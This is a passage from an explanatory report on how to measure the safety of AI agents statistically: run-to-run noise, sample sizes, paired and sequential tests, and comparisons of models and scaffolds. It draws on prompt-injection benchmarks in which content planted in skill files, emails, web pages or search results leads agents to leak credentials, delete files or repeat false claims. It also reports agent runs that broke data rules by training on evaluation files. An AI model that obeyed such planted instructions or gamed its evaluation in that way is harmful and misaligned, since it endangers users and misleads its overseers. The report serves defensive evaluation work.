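*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) instead repeated one task many times. In each run, an agent had to improve working code that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never saw. The central experiment used 312 of the 584 runs, with 52 runs for each pairing of three coding agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models. The three agents differ in their scaffolds,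 so changing the agent while keeping the model means changing the scaffold.

The highest and lowest average scores among the six pairings differed by 0.0095. The typical standard deviation within one pairing was 0.0107, so two runs of the same pairing often differed by more than that gap. When the researchers compared two pairings on the same model by drawing three runs from each, the weaker pairing scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible draws.

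The ranking of the agents also reversed between models:

| Average score | pi | Hermes | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.7379 | 0.7400 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.7441 | 0.7403 |

In a statistical test, the effect of changing the model appeared to depend on the agent. But Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and they treat it as a hypothesis to test. Their planned comparison, between GLM-5.3 Flash and the larger GLM-5.3, gives stronger evidence. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, a clear difference over about 150 runs of each, but the smaller model would still have scored higher 28% of the time if each had been run only once.

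### Does harm vary as much as success?

Both studies mainly measure how well agents do their tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also checked whether each finished program obeyed the rules about data, which is closer to a safety outcome. Ten of the 312 runs broke a rule, for instance by training on a file meant only for evaluation. Five of the ten were among the 52 runs of Hermes on GLM-5.3 Flash, while two other pairings had none. The seven highest-scoring runs in the experiment were all among the ten, so a company that kept the best-scoring run would probably have kept one that broke a rule.

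There is less direct evidence on attacks, and most of it comes from short stability checks in papers about something else. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) repeated six combinations of model and attack three times each with identical settings. The standard deviation of the attack success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1. That is several times the figures for coding, but the number of attacks per combination was probably small. A mean of 13.3% with a standard deviation of 5.8, for example, is what three runs of 10%, 10% and 20% would give. The study also points to a source of variation specific to safety tests, since a language model played the attacker and improvised its side of the conversation.

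*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.3 ± 1.4% over 15 random seeds for an agent with a defence in place. The agent's success rate on harmless tasks was 94.4 ± 0.5%. Relative to the reported rates, the variation was about a sixth for attack success and a two-hundredth for success on harmless tasks.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 attack cases three times and found the total number of successful attacks fairly stable. In 27 of the 30 risk categories, the count varied by no more than one case. But each category has only two cases on average, so a difference of one is half of the possible range.

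The attack success rate can also change little between runs while many individual verdicts change. Bounite and Iklassov ran seven agents on the 400 attack cases of Agent Security Bench and changed only Python's hash seed, a setting unrelated to the agent or the attack. The seed affected the order in which the benchmark listed the agent's tools, and so whether the attacker's tool came first or last. Changing it altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts but moved the attack success rate by at most five points, because cases flipped in both directions and largely cancelled out.

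Let u be the number of tasks that are unsafe only in the second run, d the number that are unsafe only in the first, and N the total number of tasks. The harm rate changes by (u − d) / N, while the share of tasks that flip is (u + d) / N. If the two runs have identical setups, each flipped task is equally likely to go either way, and if the tasks also flip independently, the typical size of u − d is the square root of u + d. The purchasing company's rerun had six flips, so chance alone would typically change the total by about 2.4 payments, or 1.2 percentage points, and the observed difference of two payments is unremarkable.

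### Comparing the old system with itself

A tester can measure how often the whole procedure raises a false alarm instead of relying on such a formula. The tester runs the old configuration several times, splits the runs into two groups, labels one group "new", and applies the same comparison planned for the real replacement. Any alarm is false because both groups come from the same system.

Suppose the company runs reader A eight times over its 200 inboxes and counts 6, 8, 5, 9, 7, 4, 8 and 7 unsafe payments (these figures are also invented). It can compare each run with every other, which gives 56 comparisons if it counts each order separately. Or it can label four runs as the new model and the other four as the old one, which it can do in 70 ways.

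| Rule for raising an alarm | One pass against one | Four passes against four |
|---|---|---|
| Any rise in the harm rate | 26 of 56 (46%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |
| A rise of more than half a point | 16 of 56 (29%) | 11 of 70 (16%) |
| A rise of more than one point | 9 of 56 (16%) | 2 of 70 (3%) |
| A rise of more than two points | 1 of 56 (2%) | 0 of 70 |

Under the first rule, the company would reject an unchanged reader almost half the time, however many passes it averaged. With its actual margin of two points, it would do so much less often. The percentages are rough because all the comparisons reuse the same eight passes. A procedure that never raises a false alarm may also miss real harm. Whether it does depends on the number of runs, which requires a separate calculation.

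*AgentProv* (2026) describes a test, for auditing hosted models, of whether two sets of tool-use decisions come from the same model. To see how often it gave false alarms, the researchers split the samples from each of 36 models in half and tested one half against the other at 24 sample sizes. Only one of those 864 comparisons gave a false alarm, though a test that met its nominal 5% rate exactly would have produced about 43. The test is therefore very cautious, which usually makes small real differences harder to detect.

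The control measures only the old model's noise. The new model may be noisier, as the gap between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 suggests, so the company should rerun reader B as well. The control also captures only the variation caused by things that differ between reruns. If the scaffold always lists the tools in the same order, rerunning it will not show whether another order gives a different harm rate.

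### Running the old and new models side by side

Running eight passes with reader A on Monday and eight with reader B on Thursday would confound the change of model with anything else that changed in between. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) argues that demand for hosted models rises and falls with working hours, and that providers' ways of keeping responses fast under heavy load can reduce their quality. Anthropic's engineers had the impression that pass rates on coding tests changed with the time of day, though they did not measure this formally. A provider outage like the one that cut short 39 Claude runs would also affect only the model being tested that day.

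The remedy is to interleave the runs. For each inbox, the company runs reader A, reader A again and reader B close together, in a random order, with the usual resets between runs. A busy server, a changed website or an altered judge then affects all three runs about equally. The company should also spread the whole test over several days, because results from a single afternoon reflect only that afternoon's conditions.

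Drift is sometimes small. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), physicists ran the same agent set-up with GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend, and found that average performance stayed fairly stable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran their two GLM models mostly one after the other, with some overlap in days. The first and second halves of their GLM-5.3 runs had the same average to four decimal places, and a smaller earlier experiment in which the two models' runs overlapped showed a similar gain. They still could not exclude a change at the provider. Interleaving the two models' runs would have removed most of that doubt without adding any runs.

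If readers A and B come from different providers, an outage at one provider will still affect only one side of the comparison. If reader A's provider updates the model halfway through, the company's results for A will average two models under one name, and the company will have to compare the early runs with the late ones to notice.

### What temperature 0 and fixed seeds secure

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, and a fixed seed makes the draw repeatable at higher temperatures. Neither setting prevents changes in the rounding on a shared server, the state of a website or the build behind a model's name. The settings are also not always available. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 did not let users set the temperature, and the physicists who tested GPT-4.1 wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's interface offered no seed.

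A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can reduce this variation further. Atil and colleagues got identical outputs from Llama 3 8B on local hardware without the usual speed optimisations. Thinking Machines Lab's deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on that work in SGLang, a widely used serving program. Repeatability helps with debugging because an engineer can reproduce an unsafe payment and see what led to it. Replaying a recorded run serves the same purpose.

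When comparing two models, however, a repeatable result still counts as only one result. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how the system under test behaves. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, run with the simpler of their two scaffolds, solved 31.4% of issues at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. If the purchasing assistant will run at 1.0 in production, a harm rate measured at 0 is for a different configuration.

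Bounite and Iklassov show that a fixed seed can mislead. On a deterministic server, each of their agents gave the same 400 verdicts every time it ran with the same hash seed, so an identical rerun would have shown no noise. But a defence they tested on one agent appeared to lower the attack success rate by 4.5 points under one seed and by 1.8 under another. Fixing the tool order by a rule did not help, because sorting the list one way instead of the other raised some agents' attack success rates by up to 19 points. The benchmark's naming convention happened to put the attacker's tools first. Giving each case a random tool order drawn from a recorded key, and averaging over several keys, did work. For the purchasing company, that means varying the order of the emails and tools from one rerun to the next, recording each order, and using the same orders for readers A and B.

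## How many runs a comparison needs

The purchasing company's 200 runs ended in 6 unsafe payments with reader A and 22 with reader B. Whether 200 runs are enough depends first on what the company wants to estimate.

### Harm per run, or harm at least once

The harm rate h is the chance that a single run causes harm. Against a fraudster who keeps trying, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds matters more. If each attempt succeeded with probability h, independently of the others, that chance would be 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ. With a harm rate of 3%, it would be 53% over 25 attempts.

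Real attacks vary in how likely they are to succeed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), describes a test in which staff planted malicious instructions in data that an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would read. The five tasks in the instructions ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when staff tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The 80% rate suggests that some attacks almost always fail, however often they are repeated.

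The company therefore can't calculate harm over many attempts from harm per run. It has to repeat each task. Bjarnason and colleagues give an estimator for success over several attempts that works equally well for harm. If a task had c unsafe runs out of m, the chance that a random group of k of those runs includes at least one unsafe run is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. The tester averages this over all tasks. With 2 unsafe runs out of 10, a random group of five includes an unsafe run 78% of the time. The formula needs at least k runs of every task.

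Two readers with the same harm rate can differ greatly in how often a fraudster succeeds if he can keep trying. Suppose one reader always pays him on 10% of the inboxes and never on the others, while another pays him 10% of the time on every inbox. Over 25 attempts on the same randomly chosen inbox, he succeeds at least once 10% of the time against the first reader and 93% of the time against the second.

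### Runs needed to detect a rise

For harm per run, the standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of independent runs needed with each model:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₂ − h₁)².

Here h₁ and h₂ are the old and new harm rates. The value z₁ comes from the *significance level*, the chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and z₂ from the *power*, the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. At a two-sided significance level of 5% and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so the first factor is 7.85. To tell 10% from 20%, the tester needs

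7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 197 runs per model.

| Harm rates to tell apart | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| 3% and 11% | 156 |
| 10% and 20% | 197 |
| 2% and 5% | 586 |
| 3% and 5% | 1,504 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,670 |

The company's 200 runs were enough to detect a rise as large as reader B's, but far too few to detect a rise equal to the company's margin of two points. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs.

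*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gets the same result as the last row of the table and applies the same reasoning to eight published safety benchmarks. If a model produces unsafe answers 1% of the time and a new version halves that rate, HarmBench, with 400 prompts, would detect the improvement only 18.7% of the time. None of the eight benchmarks reached 80% power to detect that improvement.

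### What zero unsafe runs allow

A tester may instead want to put an upper limit on one model's harm rate. In an experiment described earlier, Wang and Mannby saw no false claims adopted in 180 runs when the strong model filled both roles. If the true rate is h, the chance of 180 clean independent runs is (1 − h)¹⁸⁰. Setting this chance to 2.5%, as a two-sided 95% interval does, gives an upper limit of 2.0%. A tester who needs only an upper limit can set it to 5% and get 1.7%. Three divided by the number of runs approximates this one-sided limit.

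After 180 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be about one in 50. A tester needs 299 clean runs to bring the one-sided upper limit on that rate below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%. These limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that a benchmark can be too small to compare two models yet large enough to bound the harm rate of one. If all 400 HarmBench prompts produced safe answers, the one-sided upper limit on the harm rate would be about 0.75%, even though 400 prompts would rarely distinguish a 1% rate from 0.5%.

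### Counting only the tasks that change

The sample-size formula treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, but the company ran both readers on the same 200 inboxes. *McNemar's test* uses that pairing. It leaves out inboxes where both readers led to the same outcome, since these don't show which reader is more harmful. If the readers were equally safe, the harmful outcome on each remaining inbox would be equally likely to come from either one, as if the same reader had been run twice.

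Suppose six tasks change after a swap, all towards harm. Six fair coin tosses all land the same way with probability 2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.031, which is below the usual 5% threshold. For five tosses, the probability is 0.0625, so a result with fewer than six changed tasks can't be significant at 5%, however many tasks the company runs.

Replacing reader A with reader B changed the results of 20 tasks, 18 of them towards harm (p = 0.0004 in a paired test). Rerunning reader A with nothing altered changed six tasks, four towards harm and two away (p = 0.69). An unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.002 for the swap.

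The paired sample size depends on s, the share of tasks on which the two models' outcomes differ. Detecting a rise of d takes roughly 7.85 × s / d² tasks. If the readers differ on 5% of inboxes, detecting a two-point rise takes about 980 tasks instead of 1,504, because inboxes that fool both readers no longer add noise. Pairing helps less when the models fail on different tasks. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of handoffs between agents, planned for 20% to 25% of its 144 pairs to differ. At its strictest significance level, 1.67%, it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points.

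### Repeated runs of the same task

The company could also get 200 runs by running 40 inboxes five times each, but the result would be less informative, because an inbox that fools a reader once is likely to fool it again. Statisticians call such data *clustered*. For m runs per task, the *design effect* is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs they are worth for estimating a harm rate across tasks of this kind.

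The company can estimate ρ from the identical rerun. Reader A's harm rate averaged 3.5% over the two passes. If runs of the same inbox were unrelated, about 2 × 0.035 × 0.965 = 6.8% of inboxes would have changed outcome, but only 3% did, so ρ = 1 − 3/6.8 ≈ 0.56. The design effect for five runs per inbox is then about 3.2, so 200 runs on 40 inboxes give about as much precision as 62 independent runs. However many times the company reran the original 200 inboxes, it would get no more precision than from about 360 single runs on new inboxes.

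*Mind the GAP* (2026) tested whether models that are safe in text are also safe when they call tools. It pooled about 252 runs for each combination of model and prompt condition, three from each configuration, which was enough to detect differences of 10 to 13 points. Its statistical test treated the runs as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are. When the researchers repeated the analysis with one random run per configuration, 13 of the 16 comparisons that had survived correction for multiple testing stayed significant. The three that did not had the smallest effects.

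A simple remedy is to combine each task's repeated runs into one score per configuration and compare those scores. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, did this after one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single pass over five tasks. With three runs of each task per configuration, the lead fell to 0.0035, and its 95% interval, calculated from five paired scores rather than fifteen, included zero. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) pairs runs by task and random seed for McNemar's test, then runs a second test that keeps all the runs of one task together.

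Runs can also be clustered in ways the task list does not show. If the company generated its 200 inboxes from ten fraudulent templates, it may have little more than ten independent tests of the readers.

### Several comparisons at once

If ten independent comparisons between equally safe configurations are each tested at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A company testing two candidate readers on five malicious tasks makes ten comparisons if it examines success on each task separately. CAISI recommends doing so because an agent that sends a harmless email does much less damage than one that runs an attacker's program.

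Bhardwaj uses the *Holm correction*. The tester sorts the p-values of m comparisons from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Suppose four comparisons give p-values of 0.0004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two differences are significant. The third is not, although it would have been if it were the only comparison.

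A company that splits its safety test into 20 kinds of fraud and corrects for making 20 comparisons might miss a real rise in one kind. It can instead choose one main comparison before running the test and treat the others as leads to follow up.

Whether to correct for multiple tests also depends on the decision. If a reader must pass all five safety tests, each showing at the 5% level that harm is within its margin, the chance of accepting a reader that is unsafe in any of them is at most 5% without a correction. If the company tests ten readers and buys any that passes, it needs a correction because each unsafe reader has its own chance of passing.

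### Showing that harm has not risen too much

Suppose a third reader, C, makes 9 unsafe payments over the same 200 inboxes. A also paid the fraudster on four of those inboxes but not on the other five, and A paid on two inboxes where C did not. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.45. A non-significant result like this doesn't show that C is as safe as A.

To support a claim of safety, the company has to assume that C is too dangerous until the data rule it out. A *non-inferiority test* does this by checking whether the upper limit of the confidence interval for the rise in harm is below the margin. C's observed rise is 1.5 points, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 3.7 points. That limit is above the two-point margin, so C fails the test even though its difference from A isn't significant. An *equivalence test* uses a margin on both sides, which suits a claim that nothing has changed,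 but the company is unlikely to reject a reader for being safer.

Even a reader exactly as safe as A may fail this test if there are too few tasks. If 3% of tasks change outcome, as they did in A's identical rerun, the company needs about 464 tasks for an 80% chance that such a reader passes. With 200 tasks, the chance is at most about half. If the new reader is actually one percentage point worse, which the margin allows, the company needs more than 1,800 tasks for the same 80% chance.

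*Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of agents that have to follow policies, applied a non-inferiority test to task performance with a preset margin of 0.10. The test covered six variants with 15 tasks each, or 90 paired runs, and treated the 15 tasks as the independent units. Four of the six variants failed because the interval was wider than the margin, which shows that there were too few tasks, not that performance fell. Two variants of the same Haiku configuration differed from the baseline by 0.133 in opposite directions. The study concludes that a proper test would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

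The choice of margin is partly a judgement about acceptable harm. *Illusion* (2026), which tests whether a defence for multi-agent systems leaves their behaviour unchanged, bases its margin on noise instead. It compared two halves of the undefended system's runs in 18 settings, found that the interval for their difference never extended beyond 0.040, and set its margin at 0.05 to keep noise from deciding the test. The purchasing company's margin, however, should depend on how many fraudulent payments it can accept. If that number is smaller than the noise, the company needs more runs rather than a wider margin.

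Bhardwaj's regression verdict combines the two ideas less successfully. A configuration fails if the difference is statistically significant and the observed drop in the pass rate is at least δ. When the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop is smaller than δ about half the time, so the verdict detects it only about half the time, however many runs there are. A theorem in the paper states that, with enough runs, the verdict detects a true drop of δ with the chosen power, but the proof covers only the significance condition.

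### Stopping before the planned number

Bhardwaj estimates that a regression check with 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios costs $25,000 to $75,000 if each run costs $5 to $15. Checking the p-value after every batch and stopping as soon as it drops below 5% can save runs, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks, the false-alarm rate is about 14%.

The statistician Abraham Wald designed the *sequential probability ratio test* to allow a decision after every run while controlling errors, and *AgentAssay* adapts it to agents. It compares two hypotheses, that the true pass rate is at least θ and that it is θ − δ or lower. After each run, the tester updates a running total:

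- an acceptable run adds ln((θ − δ) / θ), a negative number;
- an unacceptable run adds ln((1 − θ + δ) / (1 − θ)), a positive number.

The configuration passes if the total falls to ln(β / (1 − α)) and fails if it rises to ln((1 − β) / α). Here α is the chance of failing a configuration that meets θ, and β is the chance of passing one whose pass rate is only θ − δ. Testing continues while the total is between the two boundaries. If the budget runs out first, the verdict is inconclusive, and Bhardwaj's deployment gate sends it to a person for review.

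Suppose the company requires 97% of runs to be safe, with δ at two points, α at 5% and β at 10%. A safe run lowers the total by 0.021 and an unsafe payment raises it by 0.511. The boundaries are −2.25 and 2.89, so a reader passes after 109 safe runs in a row, and each unsafe payment takes about 25 more safe runs to offset. The test takes about 410 runs on average whether the harm rate is 3% or 5%, compared with about 784 for a test with a fixed number of runs.

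For a safety test, β is the more important error, and 10% is high because one in ten readers with a 5% harm rate would pass. With β at 1%, a reader needs 219 safe runs in a row to pass. The test also assumes that the old configuration's 3% rate is known exactly and that runs are independent, so repeated runs of one inbox can give misleading results.

Some of the arithmetic in *AgentAssay* is wrong. In one example, with θ at 90%, δ at ten points, α at 5% and β at 10%, the paper gives about 109 runs for a test with a fixed number of runs, but its own first formula gives about 189. That formula includes a factor of two that belongs to a comparison of two measured rates, and a one-sided test against a fixed threshold needs only about 102. The paper also gives the sequential test an average of 52 runs if the agent is fine and 34 if it has regressed. Its formulas give about 54 in both cases, so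 the sequential test reduces the number of runs by about half, not the 69% that the paper claims for a regressed agent.

Bhardwaj reports larger savings from experiments. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, a saving of 78%. Every agent passed every run in these experiments, so they measure how quickly the test approves a flawless agent, not how it performs when harm is present. Bhardwaj also claims a 100% saving for the full system, which analyses runs already on record, but notes elsewhere in the paper that detecting a regression in a new version requires new runs of that version. Nobody else appears to have checked these savings.

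### Why published run counts differ

Published recommendations for the number of runs range from a handful to thousands:

| Source | One run | Difference to detect | Runs per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | A pass over 500 coding tasks | 2 points in success rate | 9 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | A pass over 500 coding tasks | 1 point in success rate | 36 |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | One attempt at one task | A model upgrade worth 0.0091 | about 21 |
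| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | One attempt at one task | Gaps between agents of 0.0067 and 0.0039 | 39 and 113 |
| *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* | One prompt | 1% harm against 0.5% | about 4,670 |

The first four rows come from nearly the same formula. For 80% power at the 5% level, each side needs about 16 × (SD / gap)² runs, where SD is the standard deviation between runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a gap of 2 points, this gives 9 runs. The formula for harm rates replaces SD² with h(1 − h), the variance of a single run. The numbers of runs differ because the sources define a run and a gap differently.

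Each run in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues covers 500 tasks, so nine runs are 4,500 attempts, and averaging over the 500 tasks removes much of the noise before the formula is applied. Each of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's runs is a single attempt, but it has a continuous score, which carries more information than a safe-or-unsafe verdict. A company that relied on their figure and ran 21 inboxes once with each reader would have only a 53% chance of seeing any unsafe payments with a reader that has a 3.5% harm rate.

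Both studies measure variation on fixed tasks. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of issues with one scaffold. If each pass had drawn 500 new issues, chance alone would have given a standard deviation of about 2.1 points between passes. It was actually 1.5, because the same easy and hard issues came up every time. Nine passes can therefore show that one model is better on those 500 issues, but they are weaker evidence about other issues. Similarly, if the purchasing company's reader B varies as little as A does, three passes with each reader would detect a two-point rise in harm on the original 200 inboxes. Detecting the same rise across all inboxes of that kind takes hundreds more inboxes.

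The gaps in the table also come from different sources. Bjarnason and colleagues chose round numbers as examples. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used the differences they had observed, and warn that using the widest gap found after the fact underestimates the number of runs needed. They recommend planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision. Finding an interaction between models takes even more runs.

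### Choosing tasks, runs per task and a stopping rule

For the purchasing company, the calculation can go as follows.

1. Before any runs, it writes down the kind of harm, the margin and what it will do if the result is inconclusive. Here it measures unsafe payments per run, allows a rise of two points, and keeps reader A unless the new reader passes.

2. It runs a pilot with the old configuration to see how many tasks change outcome by chance. Six changes in 200 tasks are compatible with a true share of up to about 6%, twice the observed 3%, so the company plans for 5%. The pilot should also test the measuring equipment. *Signed but Not Safe* uses its pilot only to check for problems such as badly formatted answers and unreadable verdicts, and doesn't estimate any effects from it.

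3. It calculates the number of tasks. Clearing an equally safe reader with a two-point margin, when 5% of tasks differ, takes about 773 tasks, so the company writes 800 inboxes. They should cover many types of fraud, and some attacks should target the new reader specifically. CAISI's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against that model, the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. If the company tunes its attacks only to reader A, it may make B look safer than it is.

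4. It chooses the number of runs per task. For harm per run, one run per reader on each inbox is usually the best use of the budget. Readers A and B disagreed on 10% of inboxes, while A disagreed with itself on only 3%, so most of the disagreement reflects lasting differences on particular inboxes, and repeating those inboxes would not average it out. Repeats are worth more when new tasks are expensive to write, or when the company wants to know the harm over k attempts, which takes at least k runs per inbox. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that one answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority safety verdict over 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and three answers did for 95%. But a majority verdict counts a prompt as safe if it led to harm in 2 of 20 runs, so three runs are not enough to find rare failures.

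5. It fixes a stopping rule. The simplest is to run all 800 inboxes and analyse them once. With a sequential test, the company sets both boundaries and a maximum number of runs in advance, and takes the inboxes in random order. It can't keep adding inboxes to a fixed-size test until the result turns out well. *Signed but Not Safe* commits to adding no samples after seeing its results, even though one of its comparisons has little power. If the company's result is inconclusive, reader A stays in place, and a second attempt needs a new plan and new inboxes.

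## Experiments that replace the only model behind an agent

Many agents contain only one language model, which reads the inputs, decides what to do, calls the tools and writes the reply. To test a replacement, the tester keeps the prompts, tools and tasks the same and changes only the *endpoint*, the address where the software sends requests to the model. In the earlier notation, (A; S, T) becomes (B; S, T). If the purchasing company gave all three jobs to a single agent, it could compare models A and B this way over its 200 inboxes.

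Published benchmarks of agent safety often test different models in the same agent, though they usually compare many models at once instead of an old model and its proposed successor. Comparing the results for any two of those models then amounts to a swap test.

### Five models in one assistant

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, tested five models in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can read a user's files and email, fetch web pages and run code. They kept OpenClaw's default system prompt and tool settings and changed only the model endpoint. The 120 test cases cover software engineering, finance, healthcare, law and server operations. In each case the user's requests are harmless, but an attacker has placed content in one of three channels, with 40 cases per channel: a "skill" file (which the agent treats as its own operating instructions), an email that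 seems to come from a colleague, or a web page. The conversation lasts up to 64 turns, and the agent meets the attacker's content only after more than 40 turns of ordinary work. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the harmful action, for instance by putting a confidential value into a document it is drafting.

The researchers ran every case three times with each model and recorded the majority outcome. The table gives the resulting attack success rates in OpenClaw.

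| Model | All 120 cases | Web page | Email | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

Wei and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests. With 120 cases, the 95% confidence interval extends eight or nine points either side of each overall rate. Four of the ten differences between pairs of models are significant in an unpaired test with the Holm correction: Sonnet 4.6 is safer than Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is safer than GPT-5.1. The 15-point gap between Sonnet and Gemini is not significant, because its p-value of about 0.02 is too high after correcting for ten comparisons. A paired test might settle the matter,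 but it requires each model's outcome on every case.

The five models rank in the same order in all three channels, which use different cases, so the order as a whole is unlikely to be due to chance. If the models were equally safe, the second and third channels would both match the order in the first only about once in 14,400 times.

Taking the majority of three runs also distorts the gaps between models. It pushes low attack success rates down and high ones up, which can make two models look further apart than they are. An attack that succeeds in 10% of runs succeeds in at least two of three runs only 2.8% of the time, and for an attack that succeeds in 90% of runs, the figure is 97.2%.

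No attack got Sonnet to forward credentials or take a destructive action such as deleting production files, while GPT-5.1 did each in 60% to 63% of cases. That difference is too large to be chance, but each category has only 15 cases. Zero successes in 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%, and that limit applies only to cases in which most runs end in harm.

The researchers refined their attacks partly by testing them on Sonnet 4.6, which probably raised its failure rate. But they also kept the credential and deletion cases, on which they had never made Sonnet fail, because those cases separate it from weaker models. Without them, Sonnet's overall failure rate would be 53% instead of 40%.

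### The same model in other scaffolds

The rates in the table were all measured in OpenClaw. To see how much the framework mattered, Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.6 in Nanobot, a lightweight agent framework, and in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw with stricter controls on files and network access. The attack success rate was 40.0% in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. They conclude that safety depends on the model and framework together.

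Their evidence for this is weak, because chance could easily produce an 8.6-point gap in samples of this size. The case counts are also unclear. One of the Nanobot rates is 33.3%, which is impossible if 40 cases are each scored by majority outcome. The percentages fit 24 cases per channel, and the researchers don't explain the difference. If the other two scaffolds faced fewer cases, some of the gap may come from which cases were selected.

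A study of search agents offers much stronger evidence. In September 2025, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, tested 17 models that answer questions with the help of web searches. For each of 300 harmless questions, they added one unreliable page to otherwise genuine search results and checked whether the answer passed on its content, such as a false health claim or a disguised advertisement. They ran each case three times and averaged the results. GPT-4.1-mini was the model in all three of these scaffolds:

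- **Search workflow.** The software searches for the user's exact question and puts the results in the prompt. The attack success rate was 90.5%.
- **Tool calling.** The model decides whether to search and what for, up to three times. The rate was 77.8%.
- **Deep research.** The software has the model split the question into parts, search, reflect and search again. The rate was 57.4%.

The main results have no confidence intervals. But both gaps would be more than four times their standard error even if the three runs of each case were counted as one, so changing the scaffold had a real effect on this model.

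Part of that effect came from the number of searches. When Dong and colleagues forced both scaffolds to make nine searches, GPT-4.1-mini's rate was 36.7% with tool calling and 46.2% with deep research, the reverse of the earlier order. Without this requirement, the tool-calling agent often stopped searching too soon. Run length also affected the rates in OpenClaw. On eight finance cases, cutting the conversation from 64 turns to 10 lowered Sonnet 4.6's rate from 77.5% to 50% and GPT-5.1's from 95% to 75%. GPT-5.1's rate remained higher, but both rates are hard to interpret without knowing the length of the conversation.

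The models in SafeSearch also differed greatly within one scaffold. With tool calling, the attack success rate was 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers tested the Claude 4.5 models two months after the others, reusing stored search results where they could. The delay could hardly explain a gap of 73 points, but it could matter for smaller gaps. GPT-4.1-mini's rate with up to three searches was 77.8% in the main experiment and 74.6% in the experiment that varied the number of searches allowed, apparently under the same settings. With 300 cases, two models near the middle of the range need to differ by about eight points to rule out chance.

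These rates don't estimate how often search agents mislead people in practice, because the researchers kept only cases where a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered safely without the planted page but was misled by it. GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the planted pages and judged the answers, including its own. In a manual check, people agreed with its safety verdicts more than 95% of the time.

### New versions and several judges

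Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested 12 models, including an older and a newer version from each of two model families. They built 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools. In each one, the agent has a limited job, such as preparing a building permit for approval, and GPT-5.4 plays a user who keeps pressing the agent to go beyond that job. They ran each scenario once with a prompt that trusted the agent to work independently and once with a prompt that warned it about safety, for a total of 2,144 runs per model. They did not repeat any run under identical conditions.

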